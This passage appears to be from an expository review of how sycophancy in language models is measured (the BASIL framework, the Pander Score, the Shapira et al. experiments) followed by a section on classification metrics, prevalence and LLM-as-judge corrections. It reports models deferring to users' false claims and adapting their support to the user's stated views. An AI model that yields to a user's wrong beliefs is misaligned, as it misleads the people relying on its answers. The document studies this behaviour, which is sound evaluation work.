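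The same rule explains how a model can accept corrections and resist misleading suggestions even when it can't tell them apart. Suppose its confidence in an answer is 60 percent when the answer is wrong and 90 percent when it is right. If a user who is right 80 percent of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 27 percent for the wrong answer and 69 percent for the right one, so it should change the wrong answer and keep the right one. Measures such as A therefore partly reflect how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, not only how it responds to other people's opinions.

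Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that one should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, because a model can't know whether the claim will prove correct. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same false claims from different sources. The models followed a claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but far more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or another apparently credible source. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's.

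To test whether the models were trying to please the user, Shapira and colleagues told them in some cases that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false belief influenced the models about as much in these cases as when the user would see the answer. This suggests that the models weren't adjusting to their audience, although training for human approval could still have created a habit of agreeing with the user even when the user won't see the answer.

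The comparison with credible sources also shows why a low sycophancy score isn't always good. In a further test, half of the claims corrected an answer the model had initially got wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time, and Sonnet 5 78 percent. With a credible source, the figures were 27 and 98 percent. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead but also rarely accepted well-supported corrections.

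Opus 5 may simply have been more certain of its answers, which would make any source less persuasive. Shapira and colleagues therefore also compared each model with and without instructions against sycophancy. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made the models follow credible sources less. Across the frontier models, the reduction in sycophancy and the reduction in following credible sources had a correlation of 0.87.

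### Comparing the user with a third party

BASIL, a framework from Atwell and colleagues, is designed to subtract the part of an opinion's influence that comes from its value as evidence. The model estimates the probability of an outcome under three conditions: nobody gives an opinion, a named third party says that the outcome will occur, or the user says so. Sycophancy is measured as the extra change in the model's estimate from the second condition to the third.

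Atwell and colleagues measure changes in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that cases with a very small starting probability don't skew the results. For GPT-4o-mini, a third party's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.32, and attributing it to the user added 0.08. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 0.08 and 0.07. For the smallest Llama 3.2 model, a third party's opinion had almost no effect (−0.04), but attributing it to the user added 1.16. An increase of 0.08 raises a probability of 50 percent to 52 percent, and an increase of 1.16 raises it to 76 percent.

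The size of the effect depends on how researchers ask the model for the probability. When Atwell and colleagues asked the small Llama model five times, with some randomness in its output, the user's extra effect was 0.35 instead of 1.16. Most of the models they tested were small or old by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how today's best models behave.

This comparison assumes that the user's opinion and the third party's are equally good evidence. That is doubtful if the question is about the user's own job or family, which the user probably knows more about than a stranger does. The comparison also treats the model's whole response to the third party as justified, however large it is. Atwell and colleagues suspect that mentioning only one side's opinion already hints at what the user thinks. If so, subtracting the third party's effect also subtracts some sycophancy.

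BASIL's second measure starts from the model's estimates of how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were going to occur, and how likely that evidence would be if it weren't. Bayes' rule combines these estimates into the probability the model should give after seeing the evidence. The Bayesian error is the distance between that probability and the one the model actually gives, and BASIL measures whether a user's opinion makes this error larger or smaller.

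Suppose a model gives an outcome a probability of 0.40 and considers the evidence twice as likely if the outcome will occur as if it won't. It should then raise its estimate to 0.57. If it says only 0.50, a user's opinion that moves it to 0.57 removes the error. If it already says 0.70, an opinion that moves it to 0.75 makes the error worse. For GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion increased the error by 0.097 when the model had overreacted to the evidence and decreased it by 0.104 when the model had underreacted. Over all cases, the error fell by only 0.012 because these changes mostly cancelled out.

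This measure leaves the user's opinion out of the calculation, which is right only if the opinion carries no information. A model that gave a well-informed user's opinion the right weight would often have a larger Bayesian error than one that ignored it.

### What a yes or no can hide

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure epistemic deference, which is how far a model's ordinary written replies follow the user's view. They wrote 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, such as the claim that daily social media use harms teenagers' mental health, with users ranging from sceptical to convinced. Two other language models then estimated how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim, expressed as the price its writer would consider fair for a bet that pays one dollar if the claim is true.

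For each claim, the researchers fitted a line that predicts the log-odds of the reply from the log-odds of the prompt. They used log-odds because a change from 95 to 99 percent requires much more evidence than one from 50 to 55 percent. The average slope, times 100, is the Pander Score. A score of 0 means the model's support doesn't depend on the user's view, and a score of 20 means the model's support moves about a fifth as far as the user's.

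In ordinary conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7 and GLM-5.2 scored 28. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a sign or a report, their scores rose to 19, 18 and 70. All 18 models deferred more in tasks than in conversation. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered, because helping someone argue one side of a debate isn't sycophantic.

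A yes/no test would miss much of this movement. Suppose a model with a slope of 0.28 gives a claim a probability of 0.90 when the user is neutral. The model's probability falls to 0.86 if the user's support falls to 0.20, and rises to 0.93 if the user's support rises to 0.80. It answers yes to "Is this true?" all three times, so its flip rate is 0. If its neutral probability were 0.50, the same slope would take it from 0.40 to 0.60 as the user's support rose from 0.20 to 0.80, and its answer would change from no to yes.

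Huang and Zhang found that a user's opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often on moral stories where a model's own answers varied from one attempt to the next. The models may have been equally deferential on all the stories, since the same change in odds moves a probability near 0.50 more than one near 0 or 1. For example, an opinion that divides the odds by 4 lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.20, but lowers 0.98 only to 0.92.

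The Pander Score also assumes that the user's opinion isn't evidence. To make this plausible, Botas and colleagues chose claims on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and they removed prompts that contained new evidence. A model that ignores everyone would still score 0, so a low score doesn't show that a model would accept a good argument.

The order of the models is more reliable than the sizes of their scores. Two language models wrote the prompts, and every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on one writer's prompts than on the other's. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 answered the same prompts, but if they had answered different sets, this effect could have produced a difference as large as the one between them. Using either set alone reversed none of the clear differences between models in conversation.

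The same answer can be too deferential or not deferential enough, depending on how much evidence an opinion provides. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.50 when it sees no opinion, 0.70 when a third party supports the claim, and 0.75 when the user does.

| What the user's opinion is worth | Justified probability | The model's answer of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as in the Pander Score and BASIL's Bayesian measure | 0.50 | 0.25 too high |
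| As much as the model gave the third party, as in BASIL's log-odds measure | 0.70 | 0.05 too high |
| As much as that of someone who is right 80 percent of the time | 0.80 | 0.05 too low |

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by telling the model how reliable the user is. Shapira and colleagues did this for other sources by stating what percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly. The models followed the source more often as the percentage rose. Researchers could do the same for users and compare the model's probabilities with those from Bayes' rule. They could also tell the model that a coin toss decided which view the user would express. The opinion would then carry no information, so any effect on the answer would be more than the evidence justified.

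## What happens when yes-cases and no-cases are unequal in number?

Many of the tests described so far had about as many yes-cases as no-cases, because researchers chose the cases. In everyday use, the two are rarely equal. For example, most messages on a platform don't break its rules, so a model that looks for violations gets few yes-cases. Several common measures change with prevalence, the share of cases whose right answer is yes, even when the model's behavior stays the same.

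### Which measures change with prevalence?

Write p for prevalence, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. The yes-rate, y, is then

y = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) show that prevalence and the two rates determine every share in the two-by-two table, so we can write any measure based on the table in terms of these three numbers.

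| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | p · TPR + (1 − p)(1 − FPR) |
| Precision | p · TPR / y |
| F1 | 2p · TPR / (p + y) |
| Cohen's kappa | 2p(1 − p)J / (p + y − 2py) |
| Matthews correlation | J · √[p(1 − p) / (y(1 − y))] |
| Balanced accuracy | (J + 1) / 2 |
| J | TPR − FPR |

Cohen's kappa measures how far a model's agreement with the labels exceeds what chance would produce, given how often the model answers yes and how often the label is yes. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the labels and the model's answers, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Its square equals J times markedness, and Doolittle proposed this squared value as a score for Finley's tornado forecasts.

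Model B from the worked example has a true-positive rate of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. The table shows what happens to its scores when only prevalence changes.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Kappa | Matthews | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
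| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

As yes-cases become rarer, Model B's accuracy rises and its F1 falls, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the model had improved or got worse, depending on the measure they looked at. Accuracy rises because Model B is better on no-cases, which make up a growing share of the test. F1 falls because precision falls, as there are more no-cases to produce false positives and fewer yes-cases to find. Kappa and the Matthews correlation are highest when the classes are roughly equal in size, and kappa equals J when they are exactly equal.

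J and balanced accuracy depend only on the two rates, so they stay the same as long as the rates don't change. In practice, the rates often do change (discussed at the end of this section).

### Using a model to measure how common something is

Developers often use one language model as a judge of other models' responses. The judge might label each response as violating a rule or not, and the developers then compare how often each model breaks the rule. Collot and colleagues asked which measure they should use to choose a judge. Rearranging the formula for the yes-rate gives

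y = FPR + J · p

The share of responses that the judge flags is therefore a linear function of the true share of violations, with slope J. If one model breaks the rule 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge with a J of 0.60 will flag its responses 6 points more often on average. The judge's false positive rate adds the same amount to both models' flagged shares, so it cancels out in the comparison.

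In the first example, two judges labelled 1,000 responses, of which 83 really were violations. The strict judge flagged 196 responses and the lenient judge flagged 116.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.427 | 0.423 |
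| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The lenient judge has the higher accuracy and F1, but the strict one has the higher J. Accuracy is an especially poor guide here, because a judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.92, higher than either judge's.

Collot and colleagues conclude that the strict judge is better for comparing models because its larger slope, J, preserves more of the true difference between them. But the measured shares also contain random noise, which grows as the yes-rate, y, approaches one half, so a judge that flags more responses usually produces noisier shares. A judge's ability to detect a small difference depends on the slope divided by this noise, or J / √[y(1 − y)]. At a given prevalence, this ratio is proportional to the Matthews correlation, and by this measure the two judges are practically tied.

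In their second example, the judge with the higher J has the lower Matthews correlation. A fifth of the responses were violations. The first judge caught 25 percent of them with a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent, for a J of 0.225. The second caught 20 percent with no false positives, for a J of 0.20. Collot and colleagues call the first judge better, but its Matthews correlation is 0.35, compared with 0.41 for the second. To detect the same small difference between two models, the first judge would need about a third more responses from each.

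Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models whose true violation rates lay between 1 and 50 percent. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They used each measure to choose a judge based on a set of labelled responses. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge in 75.2 percent of scenarios, compared with 70.7 percent for macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for yes and the F1 for no), 67.5 percent for accuracy and 61.7 percent for F1. When violations were very rare in the labelled set, the harm from choosing by accuracy more than doubled, while balanced accuracy did only slightly worse.

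This supports balanced accuracy over accuracy and F1, with two reservations. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's true-positive and false-positive rates at random from 0 to 1, so half of their judges had a J below 0 and would tend to rank models backwards. Few developers would consider such a judge, and the measures might differ less if the simulation included only plausible judges. The simulation also left out the Matthews correlation, which would have been a more interesting comparison.

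### Recovering the true share

If we know a judge's two rates, we can solve the straight line for the true prevalence:

p = (y − FPR) / J

Jain and colleagues used this correction for graders of student feedback. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language-model judges. Suppose the strict judge flags 250 of 1,000 responses from a new model. The corrected estimate is (0.25 − 0.145) / 0.614, or about 17 percent. The 95 percent interval, which accounts for uncertainty in both the new sample and the judge's rates, runs from about 11 to 23 percent.

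Dividing by J makes the variance of the estimate grow with 1/J², so a judge with half the J needs roughly four times as many cases for the same precision. At a J of 0, the judge flags the same share of responses whatever the true prevalence, so that share can't be used to estimate prevalence.

The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to estimate how often pairs from different reviewers of the same paper were similar. On labelled pairs, the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so even if no pairs were similar, it would call about 3.2 percent of them similar. Whenever the measured share was below that, the corrected estimate would have been negative, so the study set it to zero.

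The true rate is harder to estimate when a judge flags nothing, but we can still set an upper limit on it if we know the judge's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 0.2, no flags among 1,000 independent cases would make a true rate above about 1.5 percent unlikely. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which is about judges of automated customer transactions, reports a batch with no flags and concludes that we can't learn anything about the true rate from a flag rate near zero. That is too strong when sensitivity is known, but the study couldn't set such a limit because it had measured sensitivity for kinds of error and not for single turns of a conversation.

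A more serious problem is that a judge's rates can depend on which model's responses it is judging. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A yes meant that the judge called an answer correct. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, with an interval that included 0.

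Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows what each method estimated for its lead over Qwen.

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's grades, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same judge rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

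Using the same rates for both models made the error larger and still gave an interval that firmly excluded the truth. Using separate rates avoided false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ takes the share of correct answers in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's grades on that sample and on the remaining answers. The weight on this adjustment shrinks toward zero as J does, so a poor judge has little influence. On these questions, PPI++ got the direction of the lead right but overestimated its size. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, with an interval, before relying on any corrected comparison.

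### Rare cases and the precision of J

J doesn't change with prevalence if the two rates don't, but an estimate of J becomes less precise when one class is small. With n₁ yes-cases and n₀ no-cases, all independent, its standard error is

√[TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

For the strict judge, with 83 yes-cases and 917 no-cases, the 95 percent interval is about ±0.09. The yes-cases contribute 94 percent of the variance, so labelling ten times as many no-cases would barely narrow the interval. Splitting the original 1,000 labels evenly between the classes would narrow it to about ±0.05. Someone who can choose which responses to label should therefore look for more violations, provided they are typical.

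The lenient judge's J has an interval of about ±0.11. If we treat the two scores as independent, the gap of 0.12 has an interval from −0.02 to 0.27, so we can't say the strict judge's true J is higher.

But the judges labelled the same 1,000 responses, so their scores aren't independent. If the set happens to contain many subtle violations, both judges will miss more of them, and subtracting one score from the other cancels out this shared effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question. The more often two models make mistakes on the same questions, the more precise the comparison becomes.

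How much pairing helps in comparing the two judges depends on how their answers overlap, which the totals don't show. If the strict judge flagged everything the lenient judge flagged and more, the interval for the gap shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.21, which excludes 0. If their answers overlapped as little as the totals allow, the interval would be about ±0.17, wider than under independence. The gap is statistically significant only if the lenient judge caught six or fewer violations that the strict judge missed. This comparison is possible only if researchers publish each judge's answer to every item.

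The bootstrap is a simple way to get the interval. We draw 1,000 responses at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keep both judges' answers to each response we draw so that they stay paired. We calculate the difference in J, repeat the procedure several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

The same rule applies when a test asks several questions about one item. Miller's example is DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong, so the answers aren't independent evidence. Accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large. If a model always gave the same answer to all five paraphrases of each question in a yes/no test, the extra paraphrases would add no information. Treating the answers as independent would then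 make the standard error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases.

Tests that reverse the evidence also require resampling whole pictures, because each picture appears once with the glove and once without. J is then the average difference between the two answers for each picture. If Model B's rates came from 100 such pairs, the formula above would give an interval of ±0.11. The correct interval is ±0.10 if no pair of answers changed in the wrong direction, and ±0.13 if as many pairs did as the model's rates allow. Resampling whole pictures gives the correct width without anyone having to count those pairs.

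With more than two models, some differences will look real by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models, or 15 pairs, on 1,497 shared questions. If all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5 percent level would produce an average of 0.75 false differences across the 15 pairs, so the threshold for each pair has to be stricter.

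Resampling can't make up for having too few yes-cases. If a test has five yes-cases and the model gets all of them right, every bootstrap sample also has a true-positive rate of 1, so the interval for that rate has no width. But an exact calculation shows that five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 0.48.

### How far can one trust a yes?

The strict judge has a J of 0.61, but only 63 of the 196 responses it flagged were violations, so someone who removed every flagged response would be wrong about two times out of three. J is the difference between how often the judge flags violations and how often it flags acceptable responses. It doesn't measure how likely a flagged response is to be a violation, which is what the user wants to know.

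We can answer that question from the two rates if we know the prevalence. A flag from the strict judge raises the probability of a violation from 8 to 32 percent. If half the responses were violations, a flag would raise it from 50 to 84 percent. Precision changes with prevalence, as accuracy does, so a report that gives both rates is more useful to people with a different prevalence than one that gives only precision. J alone isn't enough for them either, as Silveira and colleagues' comparison of two medical tests showed.

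Chicco and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation because it is high only if sensitivity, specificity and precision are all high and the model's no answers are usually right as well. A high J guarantees only three of these four. (In an earlier paper, Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, had made a similar case against F1 and accuracy.)

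Chicco and colleagues give an example with 100,000 yes-cases and only 10 no-cases. The classifier says yes to 90,000 of the yes-cases and to one of the no-cases, so J is 0.80. But only 9 of its 10,009 no answers are right, and the Matthews correlation is 0.03. They call J misleading here. In another of their examples, where yes-cases are rare, a classifier has a J of 0.94, a Matthews correlation of 0.14 and a precision of 0.02. They describe this classifier as well informed but not good enough for such rare cases. The two examples are nearly the same with yes and no swapped, and the more favourable description fits both. The problem with J in the first example is its uncertainty, which is roughly ±0.19 because there are only 10 no-cases.

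Chicco and colleagues also concede that the Matthews correlation doesn't allow comparisons between tests with different prevalence. In their example, one classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.70 on a balanced test, and another has 0.80 for both on a test with 5 percent yes-cases. The second classifier is better and has a higher J (0.6 against 0.4), but its Matthews correlation is lower (0.3 against 0.4).

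They also imagine three students in a yes/no exam who, like Peirce's imaginary forecaster, copy some of the answers and guess the rest. J equals the share of answers copied, while the Matthews correlation can be far from that share when the students' yes-rate differs from the prevalence. Chicco and colleagues conclude that only J and balanced accuracy measure how far a classifier is from random guessing. That distance is the relevant quantity for testing whether a model's answers depend on the evidence. The Matthews correlation and precision are better suited to choosing a judge to detect small differences or deciding whether to act on a flag.

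### What J assumes about the cost of errors

J gives equal weight to the two error rates, so a single error counts for more when it occurs in the smaller class. In the example with the two judges, one missed violation lowers J by 1/83 and one false alarm lowers it by 1/917. Choosing a judge by J therefore treats a missed violation as about 11 times as bad as a false alarm, while choosing by accuracy treats them as equally bad.

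Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, derives this in general. Let r be the weight on errors among yes-cases and 1 − r the weight on errors among no-cases. Maximising J amounts to setting r to 1 − p, where p is the prevalence. Individual errors of the two kinds therefore get equal weight only at a prevalence of 50 percent, although Youden described his index as treating them as equally undesirable. At 25 percent, J gives one missed patient the same weight as three healthy people wrongly diagnosed, and at 75 percent the ratio is reversed. Smits finds it hard to believe that anyone's view of an error would change in this way. For example, an oncologist presumably doesn't consider a missed lung cancer less serious in men just because more men have the disease.

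Smits accepts that the relative harms J implicitly assigns to the two kinds of error are sometimes reasonable. When a disease is rare, a positive screening result usually leads only to another appointment, so a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed case. When most people tested have the disease, a positive result may lead directly to surgery, so a false positive does more harm. He objects to using J by default, without considering how much harm each kind of error does.

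The strict judge catches 16 more violations than the other judge but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation caught. It is the better choice if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as raising a false alarm. A developer might well think so if flagged responses go to a quick human check, but might not if flags automatically suspend accounts.

This matters when someone uses J to set a threshold or choose a model for a job, but not much when the aim is only to find out whether a model uses the evidence, because then nobody acts on the answers. Smits suggests that a test still in development doesn't need a threshold, and that its developers can use the area under the ROC curve instead.

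### When the rates themselves change

J is independent of prevalence only if the kinds of yes-cases and no-cases stay the same when their numbers change. In medicine, they often don't. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds of detecting a sick person were 1.47 times as high, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy one were 0.47 times as high. A test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in the low-prevalence studies would have about 0.85 and 0.81 in the high-prevalence studies, and its J would fall from 0.70 to 0.66.

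An earlier, smaller analysis by Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found a less regular pattern. Prevalence had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to fall as prevalence rose, but sensitivity didn't change in a consistent direction.

One reason is the spectrum effect, which *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains with a simulation. Doctors diagnose many diseases when a continuous trait, such as blood sugar, passes a cut-off. Tests measure the trait with some error, so the people they misclassify are mostly close to the cut-off. If the whole population's blood sugar rises, more people have diabetes and a smaller share of them are borderline, so sensitivity goes up. A larger share of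 the healthy people are now borderline, so specificity goes down.

The mix of cases can affect sensitivity and specificity even when prevalence is the same. In their simulation, 20 percent of people had the disease. When the trait followed a single bell curve, the test had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. When the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, these rose to 0.98 and 0.99. Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe an imaginary test for bacterial infection that researchers first tried on 40 hospital patients with an infection and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity were both 0.97, so J was 0.94. In the general population they were 0.72 and 0.92, so J was 0.64.

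Yes/no tests of language models can have the same problem, because their makers often collect clear examples of each class. Suppose a judge catches 95 percent of blatant violations and 40 percent of subtle ones, and has a false-positive rate of 10 percent. If four fifths of the violations in the test are blatant, J is 0.74. If only one fifth of the violations in real use are blatant, J there is 0.41. Developers can correct for this by reporting the rate for each kind of case and weighting the rates to match the mix of cases in real use.

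Labelling errors also lower the measured J more when one class is rare. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 responses are violations, and human labellers get 1 percent of each class wrong. They label 99 of the 100 violations correctly, but also label 99 acceptable responses as violations. Half of the labelled yes-cases are then actually no-cases, so a perfect judge would have a measured J of only 0.50. With equal classes and the same error rate, its measured J would be 0.98.

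Finally, a model may change how readily it says yes as prevalence changes. Adjusting the criterion to the prevalence can raise accuracy but lower J, as with the judge of AI-written texts in an earlier example. In signal detection theory with equal spreads, accuracy is highest when the criterion, c, is ln((1 − p)/p)/d′, where p is the prevalence. For a model with a d′ of 2, this criterion gives a J of 0.68 when half the cases are yes-cases, 0.44 when a tenth are, and 0.10 when a hundredth are.

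A language model that gets each question in a separate conversation has no information about how common yes-cases are in the test. It can get this information if the prompt states a percentage, as in the experiment with German texts, or possibly if the prompt contains many cases at once or developers train it on a set with the same imbalance. The result would look much like the medical pattern, with higher sensitivity and lower specificity at higher prevalence, so a researcher can't tell from the two rates alone whether the cases or the model changed. The researcher can check by putting a fixed set of cases into several batches and varying only how many yes-cases surround them. If the answers to the fixed cases shift, the model is adjusting to the batch. If those answers stay the same while J changes for the whole batch, the added cases are easier or harder than the fixed ones.
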